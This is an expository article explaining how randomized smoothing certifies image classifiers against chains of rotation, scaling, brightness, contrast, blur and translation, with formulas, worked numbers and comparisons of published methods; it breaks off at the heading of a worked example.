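# Certifying image classifiers against chains of geometric and photometric changes by randomized smoothing

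## What a certificate against chained image changes promises

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Today it is almost always a neural network. A network that labels ordinary photographs well can still fail when someone deliberately alters one. The best-known alteration is a faint pattern of pixel noise that people do not notice. An attacker can also rotate the picture, brighten it, blur it or raise its contrast, or make several of these changes in a row. Researchers call these changes semantic transformations because they alter many pixels but leave the content alone. A photograph of a car still shows a car after it is rotated by 10 degrees. The slides *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, by Li, Weber and colleagues, show failures of this kind that the testing tool DeepXplore found on Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving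 platform.

A certificate is a proof that no change of a given kind, within set limits, alters a classifier's prediction for a particular image. Randomized smoothing, which runs a classifier on many random variants of an image and takes the most common prediction, has made such proofs possible for large networks.

### The attacker and the goal

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind those slides, defines what the attacker can do. Given an image x and a transformation φ with a parameter α, the attacker chooses any α from a set S, the attack range, and submits the altered image φ(x, α) to the classifier. If φ is a rotation and S runs from −30 to 30 degrees, the attacker may pick 7 degrees, or 29.98. If φ is a chain, meaning two or more transformations in a fixed order, then α is a list of numbers covering all the steps, and S limits how far each number may go.

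The certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network and tries as many values in S as they like. It gives no protection if the attacker reorders the chain, adds a step to it or uses values outside S.

The defender wants a classifier g for which

g(φ(x, α)) = g(x) for every α in S.

Verifying that the label stays the same for every allowed change is difficult because angles and brightness changes are real numbers. Even a narrow range contains infinitely many altered images, and testing a fine grid of them leaves gaps. (Shifts by whole pixels are an exception, since there are finitely many and a computer can check each one.) The equation requires only an unchanged answer, so a classifier that answers "cat" to everything satisfies it. Researchers therefore count a certified image as a success only if the label is also correct.

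Li and colleagues attacked ordinary, undefended networks on 500 test images from each of two standard collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "frog" and "ship". ImageNet contains full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, and Li and colleagues resized and cropped these to 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives the share of images that the networks still labelled correctly.

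| Attack range | ImageNet, random attack | ImageNet, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, random attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.4% | 74.4% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Brightness within 40% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| Contrast and brightness within 40% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 9.6% |
| Rotation within 30° | 40.0% | 37.0% | 21.6% | 21.4% |
| Rotation within 30°, brightness within 20% | 22.4% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 9.0% |

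On ImageNet, 1.2% is 6 images out of 500. The random attack requires no knowledge of the network. It draws 100 parameter values uniformly from the range and succeeds if the network misclassifies the image at any one of them. For the adaptive figures, Li and colleagues report the more damaging of two more sophisticated attacks. One draws values mostly from near the ends of the range, where errors are more likely. The other starts from such a draw and adjusts each parameter in small steps, for ten rounds, in whichever direction most worsens the network's prediction.

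Chains do more damage than their separate steps. Rotation alone leaves the ImageNet network with 40.0% accuracy, and adding a modest brightness change removes nearly half of that. Part of the collapse in the contrast and brightness row may come from pixel values that no ordinary image file contains. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full intensity), but Li and colleagues, like most of the earlier work they compare against, do not cut altered values off at those limits, so a 40% brightening produces values above 1. The rotation row does not have this problem, and the network still loses about half its accuracy there.

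Training the network on altered images often helps, but testing it against a hundred attacks shows only that those hundred failed. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound, which led researchers to look for proofs of robustness.

### How randomized smoothing works

The method starts from any trained network, called the base classifier, and builds a second one around it, called the smoothed classifier. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many randomly altered copies, runs the base classifier on each and returns the most common label. The alterations are drawn from a probability distribution called the smoothing noise. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that the base classifier gives the leading label under that noise. In an example from the slides by Li and colleagues, the base classifier labels 80% of the random copies "panda", 15% "monkey"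 and 5% "cat". The smoothed classifier therefore returns "panda", with p_A = 0.80 and a runner-up probability p_B = 0.15.

A tiny change to a picture can flip the base classifier's answer, but it can't as easily flip the vote over random copies of the picture. This is because most random copies of the changed picture could equally well have come from the original, and the base classifier gives the same answer on a given image whichever picture it came from.

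Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this into an exact guarantee for one kind of noise. They add an independent Gaussian (bell-curve) random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every altered picture whose Euclidean distance from the original is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

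The Euclidean distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) = −1.04. If the panda's votes came from pixel noise with σ = 0.5, the radius would be (0.5/2) × (0.84 + 1.04) = 0.47.

The proof uses the worst case among all base classifiers that answer "panda" on 80% of the noisy copies, which is the one that loses the most panda votes when the picture moves by a distance d. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, this classifier has a flat boundary between "panda" and everything else, perpendicular to the direction of the move. Even that classifier keeps a panda probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and by the same reasoning no other class can have a probability above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). For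 the panda, these two values meet at about 46% when d reaches 0.47, so "panda" is ahead at any shorter distance.

This argument doesn't depend on how the base classifier works inside, so smoothing could scale to ImageNet in 2019, when other certified defences could not handle networks of the necessary size. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their method classifies 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the leading label, then 100,000 new ones to obtain a lower bound on p_A. This bound fails at most 0.1% of the time, so a certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The method assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and would reduce the panda's radius to 0.42. If the lower bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.

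### Three ways to count success

A certificate applies to a single image, so researchers summarise a classifier by the share of test images that pass. Benign accuracy is the share of unaltered images the smoothed classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly and for which the proof covers the entire attack range. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the attacks researchers tried.

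True robust accuracy, the share of images that withstand every attack in the range, lies between certified accuracy and empirical robust accuracy. Certified accuracy can be too low because a proof may fail for an image that no attacker could exploit, and empirical robust accuracy can be too high because a better attack may exist. For their smoothed ImageNet classifier under contrast and brightness changes of up to 40%, Li and colleagues report a benign accuracy of 72.2%, an empirical robust accuracy of 68.4% and a certified accuracy of 61.4%. Leaving aside the small statistical error, true robust accuracy on the 500 images tested is therefore between 61.4% and 68.4%. The undefended network has no certified accuracy because it takes no vote from which to derive a proof.

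### Why a pixel distance does not stretch to a brightness change

The Gaussian result is not enough to certify a classifier against chained image changes. A brightened picture is just a picture with different pixel values, so one could check whether it lies within the certified radius, but the arithmetic rules out relying on that check.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Brightening it by 10% adds 0.1 to each number, so the Euclidean distance between the original and brightened images is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. For an ImageNet image, the slides by Li and colleagues give a distance of about 38.7 for the same shift.

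Certified radii are far smaller. With the best noise level for each radius, Cohen and colleagues certify 43% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 14% at 1.5. On ImageNet they certify 49% at 0.5 and 12% at 3.0. A radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 allows a uniform brightness shift of 0.9% of the pixel range, or about two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

More noise would not close the gap. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, the statistical bound would cap the radius at about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues tried noise only up to σ = 1.00, so no CIFAR-10 image in their tests could have reached a radius of 5.5. That radius would require a unanimous vote and a σ of at least 1.45. The smoothed classifier's benign accuracy had already dropped from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1.00.

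A sharper proof would not help either, because Cohen and colleagues also show that their radius is the best possible. For any change beyond it, some base classifier with the same vote shares has a smoothed version that changes its answer. Gaussian pixel noise certifies only a ball, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes the resulting search for methods that certify regions of other shapes. A ball is particularly wasteful for brightness because it covers changes in all 3,072 directions, while brightening or darkening a picture moves it along a single line.

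The noise should therefore be the same kind of change the attacker makes. For brightness, one can brighten each copy by a single random amount instead of adding a separate random number to each pixel. If the attacker has already brightened the picture by b, the amounts add, and the total change follows the same bell curve with its centre moved from 0 to b. The same proof then applies, with σ and R now measuring brightness. With σ = 0.4 and the panda's vote shares, the answer holds for any brightness shift of up to 37%, which on a CIFAR-10 image is a pixel distance of more than 20. The trade-off is that this certificate offers no protection against pixel noise.

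### What chains add to the problem

The brightness argument relied on the fact that the attacker's change followed by the random change equals a single change of the same kind, whose parameter is the sum of the two. Chains often lack this property.

If a chain adds 0.1 to every pixel value and then doubles the result, a pixel at 0.05 becomes 0.3, and a second pass takes it to 0.8. A single pass that adds 0.15 and multiplies by four has the same effect as the two passes. Adding the two brightness parameters would give 0.2 instead of 0.15, and the pixel would end at 1.0. Li and colleagues call the chain resolvable because an equivalent single pass exists, but the brightness parameter of that pass depends on the earlier contrast change. As a result, the attacker can change the bell curve's width as well as its position, so Cohen and colleagues' radius formula, which assumes a shift by a fixed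 amount, does not apply as it stands.

Rotation and scaling cause a different problem. The pixels of a rotated or scaled image do not line up with the original grid, so software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby original pixels, usually the four nearest. This resampling, called interpolation, blurs the image slightly each time. Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice therefore gives different pixels from rotating it by 30 degrees once, and in general no single rotation of the original reproduces the twice-rotated image. The random copies of the attacker's image may then have no images in common with the random copies of the original, so the proof can no longer rely on their overlap. Restoring that overlap requires a bound on the interpolation error, which is the pixel distance that resampling introduces.

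Resampling also affects what a certificate guarantees to someone running a classifier. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out that with pixel noise, a defender can certify a received picture even if an attacker has already altered it, because the original gets the same label if it lies within the certified radius of the received picture. This fails for rotation, because rotating the received picture back does not recover the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore distinguish a guarantee for each incoming image, which requires an extra procedure to reconstruct what the original could have been, from a guarantee computed in advance on a test set, which holds on average for similar images. The certified accuracies of Li and colleagues are of the second kind. They give the share of clean test images that no attacker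 within the range could have turned into an error, but an operator cannot tell from them whether a particular incoming picture has this protection.

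## Writing down the chain and finding the certificate that fits it

The proof a chain needs depends on how its steps combine, so before anyone trains a network, the defender writes down the transformations, their order, and each one's parameter and its range. For example, the chain might rotate the image by r degrees, with r between −30 and 30, and then add b to every pixel value, with b between −0.2 and 0.2.

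Li and colleagues require a transformation's parameters to determine the altered image completely. "Rotate by 10 degrees" meets this requirement only once the defender has fixed the interpolation rule and the colour that fills the empty corners. These choices are part of the transformation's definition, and the attacker cannot vary them.

The order of the changes matters because adding 0.1 to x and then doubling gives 2x + 0.2, while doubling first gives 2x + 0.1. It also affects how to read a published range. Li and colleagues apply brightness first in their proofs, using e^k(x + b), but they state their experimental ranges for (1 + c)x + b, which applies contrast first. Converting the second form to the first gives k = ln(1 + c) and divides the brightness parameter by 1 + c. If c and b each range from −0.4 to 0.4, k ranges from −0.51 to 0.34, and the converted brightness parameter can reach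 0.67 at the lowest contrast but only 0.29 at the highest. Entering 0.4 for both limits in the proof's formula would therefore leave part of the intended range uncovered.

### Does applying the chain twice equal applying it once?

With the list complete, the defender treats the whole chain as one transformation φ, whose parameter α is the list of all the numbers. The test is whether two passes through the chain always give the same picture as one pass with some other parameter. For every α and β there must be a γ for which

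φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ),

and the same γ must work for every image x.

The attacker applies the chain first, with a chosen α, and the smoothed classifier then applies it again with random values of β. If every such pair of passes is equivalent to one pass with a single γ, the random copies of the attacked image are also copies of the original image, drawn from a different distribution. The proof can then compare two distributions over a few parameters instead of thousands of pixel values.

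Li and colleagues call a transformation that passes this test resolvable. The resolving function, written γ_α(β), gives γ. If this function is α + β, the transformation is additive, and the attacker can shift the smoothing noise but not change its shape.

The resolving function must also be injective, so different values of β never give the same γ. It must be continuously differentiable, so it has no jumps or kinks, and its Jacobian, which measures how much it stretches or squeezes a small region of parameters, must never be zero. These conditions ensure that the noise still has a probability density after the attack, which the proof needs because it uses the ratio of the densities before and after the attack.

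A contrast change shows how the conditions can fail. Suppose the parameter is the factor that multiplies each pixel value, and its range includes zero. An attacker who chooses zero turns the picture black, and every later factor leaves it black. Every random value of β then gives the same γ, so the noise collapses to a single point. Writing the factor as e^k avoids this, because e^k is never zero. It also makes the parameter additive, because multiplying by e^(k₁) and then by e^(k₂) equals multiplying by e^(k₁+k₂).

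### Blur: the squared radii add

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weight of a pixel at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/(2α)), where α is the squared radius of the blur. Li and colleagues prove that blur is additive in α. An image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the blur shrinks a wave of frequency ω by the factor exp(−2π²ω²α). Blurring with α and then with β multiplies the two factors, so the exponents add, and the result is the same as one blur with squared radius α + β.

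The squared radii of successive blurs add, so a blur of radius 3 followed by a blur of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5 (9 + 16 = 25). Using the radius itself as the parameter would lose this additive form. Published ranges also use the squared radius, so a limit of 36 means a blur radius of up to 6 pixels.

A Gaussian blur cannot sharpen a picture, so its parameter cannot be negative. The random blur parameters must therefore be drawn from a distribution without negative values, such as the exponential distribution.

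### Contrast with brightness: the brightness parameters do not add

Take the map e^k(x + b) and apply it with parameters (k₁, b₁), then with (k₂, b₂). The second pass acts on the output of the first:

e^(k₂) · (e^(k₁)(x + b₁) + b₂).

Taking e^(k₁) outside the bracket means dividing b₂ by it, which gives

e^(k₁+k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂).

This is one pass with parameters (k₁ + k₂, b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂), so the chain is resolvable. The contrast parameters add directly, but the second brightness parameter must be rescaled by the earlier contrast change before it is added to the first.

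Suppose the first pass adds 0.1 and halves the result, and the second adds 0.1 and doubles it. A pixel at 0.3 goes to 0.2 and then to 0.6. The two contrast changes cancel, and the formula gives a total brightness of 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. Adding this to the original 0.3 also gives 0.6. Adding the two brightness parameters would give a total of 0.2 and an incorrect final value of 0.5. If the doubling pass comes first, the pixel goes to 0.8 and then to 0.45, which corresponds to a total brightness of 0.15.

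No choice of parameters can make this chain additive, because a sum is the same in either order and this chain's result depends on the order.

The attacker chooses (k₁, b₁), and the smoothed classifier draws (k₂, b₂) at random. The attacker therefore shifts the noise and also multiplies the spread of its brightness part by e^(−k₁). If the attacker doubles the contrast, brightness noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 acts on the original image like noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Li and colleagues found that using the resolving function directly in their general theorem led to expressions they could not solve. Their certificate therefore first lowers the bound on p_A to allow for the changed spread, and then checks whether the lowered bound is high enough to cover the shift. A 40% cut in contrast, for example, lowers a p_A of 0.999 to 0.95.

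### Blur, translation, contrast and brightness together

Translation moves the picture horizontally or vertically. If shifts are whole numbers of pixels and nothing is lost at the edges, two shifts in a row equal one shift by their sum. Li and colleagues treat translation as additive if a mirror image of the picture fills the gap that the shift leaves, though rounding and padding can break additivity in real code.

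Chaining all four transformations gives five parameters: contrast, brightness, a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and the squared blur radius. Two passes are then six operations in a row, because contrast and brightness count as one operation. To reduce them to a single pass, one has to bring the two blurs together, the two shifts together and the two contrast-brightness changes together. This works because the three kinds of operation can trade places without changing the result:

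- Blur depends only on the positions of pixels relative to each other, and a shift leaves those unchanged.
- A shift moves pixel values around, while contrast and brightness treat every pixel alike wherever it is.
- The weights in a blur add up to one, so adding b to every pixel before the blur adds b to every pixel after it, and a common factor also carries through.

After the rearrangement, each pair merges into one step. The contrast parameters, the shifts and the squared blur radii add. As before, only brightness does not add, and it merges as b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂. The four-step chain is therefore resolvable. The argument assumes that pixel values can go above 1 or below 0. If the software clips them after the contrast change, blurring before the clipping gives a different picture from blurring after it.

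The defender has to test the chain as a whole, because it can fail even if each of its steps passes. Gamma correction, which raises each pixel value x to a power g, is resolvable because the powers multiply. Adding a constant b to change brightness is also resolvable. But applying the chain x^g + b twice with g = 2 and b = 0.1 gives x⁴ + 0.2x² + 0.11. No single power plus a constant equals that for every pixel value, so the chain is not resolvable, even though it involves no rotation or resampling.

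### Why rotation fails the test

Rotation would be additive on a continuous plane, since rotating by 15 degrees twice is the same as rotating by 30. On a pixel grid it is not even resolvable, because rotating the image requires resampling it. The usual resampling method, bilinear interpolation, traces each new pixel back to a point in the old image. An old pixel at horizontal distance dx and vertical distance dy from that point, both less than one, gets the weight (1 − dx)(1 − dy).

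Suppose a black image has one white pixel, two places to the right of the centre. If software rotates the image counterclockwise by 30 degrees in one step, the pixel directly above the white pixel's original position gets its value from a point in the original image 0.23 pixels horizontally and 0.13 pixels vertically from the white pixel. Its new value is 0.77 × 0.87, or 0.67. If the software rotates by 15 degrees twice instead, the first pass spreads the white over several grey pixels and the second averages those greys again, so the same pixel ends up at 0.37.

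| Pixel, counted from the centre | 30° once | 15° twice | 22.4° once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, one up | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Two right (where the white pixel was) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

No single rotation of the original, at any angle, produces the twice-rotated image. One rotation leaves 0.20 at the white pixel's old position only if the angle is about 22.4 degrees, in either direction. That rotation gives the other pixel 0.64 if it is counterclockwise and 0 if it is clockwise, whereas two passes give it 0.37.

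Scaling fails the test for the same reason.

### Linking one rotated image to another

A proof for rotation has to connect the images in some other way. Li and colleagues relate two altered versions of the same picture to each other. They call φ differentially resolvable if there is a resolvable transformation ψ for which

φ(x, α) = ψ(φ(x, β), δ)

for any two parameters α and β. Here δ is whatever ψ needs to turn the version at β into the version at α. Unlike the resolving function, δ may depend on the image x.

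The simplest ψ adds one image to another, pixel by pixel. For example, the image rotated by 30 degrees is the image rotated by 29.9 degrees plus the difference between the two. Adding one difference and then another is the same as adding their sum, so ψ is additive and the pixel-noise certificate of Cohen and colleagues applies to it.

This definition covers almost every transformation, because one can subtract any two pictures of the same size. It is useful when a small change in the parameter changes the picture only slightly. Li and colleagues therefore look for transformations whose pixel values change continuously with the parameter, or jump only a finite number of times. For rotation, the defender can then test images at a finite set of angles and use pixel noise to certify a radius around each one. If every image in between falls within one of those radii, the proof covers the whole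 range of angles.

The interpolation error, M_S, is the greatest pixel distance from any transformed image in the attack range to the nearest tested image, so it is the largest distance a radius has to cover. Despite its name, it includes the picture's movement between neighbouring angles as well as the effect of resampling.

### Splitting a mixed chain into smoothed and sampled parts

Many chains contain both kinds of step. For a chain that fails the test as a whole, Li and colleagues look for parameters that resolve on their own. The procedure has four steps:

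1. Divide the parameters into a group that resolves and a group that does not.
2. Smooth over the first group by drawing its values at random, as for any resolvable transformation.
3. Sample the second group by testing a finite set of values spread across its range.
4. Bound the difference between each tested value and the untested values around it, and check that the certificate is strong enough to cover that difference.

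For rotation followed by brightness, the angle goes into the sampled group and the brightness shift into the smoothed group. At each tested angle, the smoothed classifier adds one random brightness shift to the whole rotated image and independent random noise to each pixel. The brightness noise accounts for the attacker's brightness change, and the pixel noise accounts for angles between the tested ones.

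Both halves of the split are necessary. Smoothing over the angle would run into the failure described above, and leaving brightness to the pixel noise would require far too large a radius. Sampling brightness along with the angle would take far more computation. In a timing example for rotation on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues use 556 angles and classify up to 10,000 noisy copies for each. That is up to 5.6 million classifications for one image, and testing 100 brightness values at every angle would multiply the number by 100.

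The order of the chain still matters here because the certificate of Li and colleagues assumes that the brightness change comes after rotation. If it came first, the black corners that rotation leaves would stay black instead of brightening with the rest of the picture.

In principle, the method extends to blur, brightness, contrast, translation, rotation and scaling all at once. Li and colleagues advise against chains that long, partly because people can hardly recognise pictures after so many changes. They add that each extra parameter that does not resolve requires many more samples. Two such parameters with 556 values each would give more than 300,000 combinations to test. The number of these parameters matters more than the number of steps, and the four-step chain of blur, translation, contrast and brightness has no parameters of this kind.

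### Which certificate each chain needs

In the published version of their paper, Li and colleagues sort the common transformations in a chart. The table below also gives how to treat the parameters and what the proof must show. It assumes idealised transformations, without clipping or losses at the edges.

| Chain | Do two passes equal one? | Treatment of the parameters | Certificate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
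| Brightness, contrast or blur alone | Yes, and the parameters add | Smooth | A radius for shifted noise |
| Translation by whole pixels | Yes, and the shifts add | Smooth, or test every shift | A radius for shifted noise, or a complete check |
| Contrast with brightness | Yes, but brightness does not add | Smooth both | A radius corrected for the changed spread of the brightness noise |
| Blur, translation, contrast and brightness | Yes, but brightness does not add | Smooth all five | The same correction, combined with a bound for blur noise |
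| Rotation or scaling alone | No | Sample the angle or scale; add pixel noise | A pixel radius larger than the interpolation error |
| Rotation or scaling, then brightness | No, but brightness resolves on its own | Sample the angle or scale; smooth brightness; add pixel noise | A pixel radius that covers the interpolation error and the brightness range together |
| Gamma correction, then brightness | No, but brightness resolves on its own | Sample the power; smooth brightness; add pixel noise | The same kind of radius, with a new error bound for gamma correction |
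| Rotation and scaling together | No | Sample both; add pixel noise | An error bound that holds over all combinations of angle and scale |

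## Certifying rotation or scaling followed by a brightness change

Suppose an attacker may rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and then brighten or darken it by up to 20% of the pixel range. Li and colleagues certify this chain by testing a finite set of angles and smoothing over brightness, in five steps:

1. Lay a grid of N evenly spaced angles over the attack range, including both ends.
2. Rotate the clean image to each angle on the grid.
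3. Run the base classifier on many noisy copies of each rotated image. Every copy gets an independent Gaussian random number on each pixel value, with standard deviation σ, and a single Gaussian brightness shift for the whole image, with standard deviation σ_b. The votes give a lower bound on the top-class probability p_A at that angle.
4. Compute an upper bound on the interpolation error M_S, the largest pixel distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest one on the grid.
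5. Check that the correct label wins at every angle, and that the lowest p_A is high enough to cover both M_S and the brightness range.

For scaling, the grid consists of scale factors instead of angles, and the steps are otherwise the same.

The smoothed classifier labels a picture by adding pixel noise and brightness noise and taking a vote over the base classifier's predictions. It does not rotate the picture, so the base classifier must be able to recognise rotated pictures. The grid is used only in the proof, which the defender carries out in advance on clean test images.

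### What each kind of noise covers

Rotating a picture slightly further changes it only slightly. In the earlier example of a black image with one white pixel, the pixel above the white pixel's old position has a value of 0.665 after a 30-degree rotation and 0.668 after a 29.9-degree rotation. In a photograph, this small difference in rotation brightens some pixels and darkens others, in a pattern that depends on the picture. Pixel noise is suitable here because it protects against any small change to the pixel values. Brightness noise would not help, since it adds the same number to every pixel and so cannot brighten some while darkening others.

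A brightness change, by contrast, is large but adds the same amount to every pixel. In their CIFAR-10 tests of rotation followed by brightness, Li and colleagues use pixel noise with σ = 0.05 and brightness noise with σ_b = 0.2. Brightening an image by 0.2 moves it a pixel distance of about 11.1, which is 222 times the standard deviation of the pixel noise but one standard deviation of the brightness noise.

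The pixel noise can be this weak because the tested angles lie close together. If 556 angles cover the range from -10 to 10 degrees, neighbouring angles are 0.036 degrees apart, and no angle in the range is more than 0.018 degrees from a tested one. A rotation of 0.018 degrees moves even the outermost pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.005 pixels.

### Rotation alone

Let α be any angle in the attack range, and let α_i be the tested angle whose image is nearest in pixel distance. The image at α is then the image at α_i plus a difference image δ:

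φ(x, α) = φ(x, α_i) + δ.

By the definition of M_S, the length of δ is at most M_S. The simplified form of Cohen and colleagues' pixel-noise certificate guarantees the same label within a radius R_i = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) of the image at α_i, where p_A is the top-class probability at that tested angle. If R_i is larger than M_S, the image at α gets the same label as the image at α_i.

The defender does not know which tested angle will be nearest to the attacker's choice, so the condition has to hold at all of them. This gives Corollary 2 of Li and colleagues. If the same label leads at every tested angle, it also leads at every angle in the range as long as

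M_S < R,

where R is the smallest of the radii R_i.

A low p_A at one angle is therefore enough to prevent certification. With σ = 0.05, a p_A of 0.95 gives a radius of 0.082, and a p_A of 0.80 gives 0.042. If M_S is 0.05 and p_A is 0.95 at every angle except one, where it is 0.80, Corollary 2 does not certify the image.

The corollary is stricter than necessary here, because it compares the largest error with the smallest radius even when they occur at different angles. Comparing the error in each gap between neighbouring tested angles with the radii at the two ends of that gap would be equally sound. An angle with a weak vote could then still pass if the picture changes little near that angle.

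The proof also relies on N statistical estimates instead of one, and any of them could be wrong, so Li and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability of 0.1% equally among the tested angles.

### Adding the brightness change

The attacked image is now φ(x, α) + b, where b is added to every pixel value and lies between −b₀ and b₀. It differs from the nearest tested image by the difference image δ and the brightness shift b. The smoothed classifier adds random pixel noise and a random brightness shift to its input. Since δ and b add to this noise, they shift its centre without changing its spread.

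The two kinds of noise have different standard deviations, so pixel distance is no longer the right measure of that shift. If one divides every pixel difference by σ and the brightness shift by σ_b, all the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the argument for ordinary pixel noise applies again. In these units, the attack moves the centre by

√((length of δ)²/σ² + b²/σ_b²).

The label stays the same if this distance is below Φ⁻¹(p_A). Li and colleagues derive this condition from their general theorem, which also allows other noise distributions.

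The worst case is a difference image of length M_S together with a brightness shift of b₀ in either direction. Only the square of b matters, so the proof covers every smaller shift too and needs no grid of brightness values. Multiplying through by σ gives Corollary 5:

R > √(M_S² + (σb₀/σ_b)²).

R has the same formula as before, but it is now computed from votes on copies with both kinds of noise. The paper states the corollary with the class probabilities for the original image x, but the proof uses the probabilities at each rotated image, so code must also use those.

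The trade between the two steps is easier to see in noise units. Dividing by σ and squaring gives

(M_S/σ)² + (b₀/σ_b)² < (Φ⁻¹(p_A))².

The right-hand side is a budget set by the votes, and each step of the chain spends part of it. At p_A = 0.95 the budget is 1.645², or about 2.71. With the noise levels above, it leaves the following room for the interpolation error:

| Brightness range b₀ | Share of the budget spent on brightness | Largest M_S the certificate can cover |
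|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.078 |
| 0.2 | 37% | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 0.034 |

A small brightness range uses very little of the budget, because each change's contribution is squared. A range of about 0.33 or more uses the whole budget, so the certificate fails however fine the grid is.

The distances for the two changes are squared before they are added because no base classifier can be as vulnerable as possible to both changes at once. The classifier most vulnerable to brightness changes has a decision boundary perpendicular to the brightness direction, so a difference image at right angles to that direction does not bring it any closer to an error. The worst classifier for the chain lies between the worst classifiers for each change. Certifying the steps one after the other and adding their distances would therefore require a higher p_A.

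### Allowing for a small extra perturbation

Corollary 6 adds a third step, in which the attacker changes the pixel values in any way they like, as long as the total change has a length of at most r. Li and colleagues include it to represent an attacker who does not carry out the rotation and brightness change exactly as specified. The condition becomes

R > √((M_S + r)² + (σb₀/σ_b)²),

or, in noise units,

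((M_S + r)/σ)² + (b₀/σ_b)² < (Φ⁻¹(p_A))².

Here r is added to M_S before squaring because the attacker can point the perturbation in the same direction as the difference image. Their lengths then add in full, and only the pixel noise covers the total.

In their experiments with this chain, Li and colleagues set r to 0.05. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 0.0009, about a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Rounding the attacked image to that scale, as an ordinary image file does, would typically move it by slightly more than 0.05. This value of r therefore covers tiny numerical differences, but not a different interpolation method or visible noise.

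### Bounding the interpolation error

All three corollaries depend on M_S, which can't be measured directly because there are infinitely many untested angles. The slides by Li and colleagues give the basic idea for bounding it. If the image changes by at most L for each degree of rotation, and every angle is within ε degrees of a tested one, then every rotated image is within εL of a tested image.

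A worst-case speed overstates most of the real distances, though. In the paper, Li and colleagues therefore measure the distances on a second, finer grid and use a worst-case speed only between its points. In each gap between two neighbouring tested angles, they proceed as follows:

1. Place n finer angles across the gap, rotate the image to each and measure its squared distance to the images at both ends of the gap.
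2. For each pair of neighbouring fine angles and each end of the gap, average the two squared distances.
3. Keep the smaller of the two averages, since an untested image only has to be close to one end.
4. Take the largest result in the gap and add a correction for the angles between the fine ones.

The square root of the largest value over all gaps is the bound on M_S.

The correction is the spacing of the fine grid multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. Half of this correction would be enough. Between two neighbouring fine angles, the squared distance can exceed the average of its two measured values by at most half the constant times the spacing, because it must come back down to the measured value at the second angle. Li and colleagues compute the constant by summing a contribution from each pixel. Pixels far from the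 centre contribute more because they move faster, and so do pixels in bright areas with strong local contrast. Their formula gives the rate per radian, so the spacing must also be in radians.

The bound on M_S is the square root of a measured squared distance plus a correction, so the points of the fine grid must be very close together to keep the correction small. A correction of 0.01 alone makes the bound at least 0.1, which is twice the standard deviation of the CIFAR-10 pixel noise. For a bound of 0.05, the sum must be at most 0.0025.

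The fine grid requires only rotating pictures and subtracting them, not running the network. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example has 556 tested angles and 200 fine angles in each gap, which makes about 111,000 rotated pictures. Voting at every fine angle as well would take about 200 times as many classifications. The bound doesn't depend on the network, so the defender can compute it once per test image and reuse it for every classifier.

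Using more tested angles reduces the interpolation error, but each added angle requires another vote. Using more fine angles requires no extra votes and brings the computed bound closer to the true error, though never below it.

The method also assumes that the picture changes continuously with the angle. This assumption fails at the edge of a rotated photograph, where a pixel can switch from picture to empty corner at some angle. Li and colleagues avoid this by blackening everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. Pixels inside the circle always get their values from inside the original picture. On a CIFAR-10 image, this keeps 740 of the 1,024 pixels.

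Shrinking an image causes similar jumps, because the pixels at its edge turn black one row or column at a time. The number of jumps is at most the height plus the width of the image, or 64 for CIFAR-10. If the tested scales are close enough together, there is at most one jump between any two neighboring scales. The defender can then compare each untested scale with the tested scale on the same side of the jump, so the jump does not add to the error.

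Fischer and colleagues instead smoothed over the angle itself. Their interpolation error is the distance between a picture rotated twice, first by the attacker and then by the random angle, and the same picture rotated once by the sum of the two angles. They handle this error with a second layer of smoothing that uses pixel noise, so they must take a separate vote over noisy copies for each random angle. They found it too hard to compute a tight error bound for all possible random angles, so they used one that holds with high probability.

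Fischer and colleagues divide the attacker's range into small pieces to tighten their bound, but this cannot reduce the underlying error, which comes from resampling the picture twice. Li and colleagues' method lets the defender make the error for rotation as small as needed by testing more angles.

### A worked example

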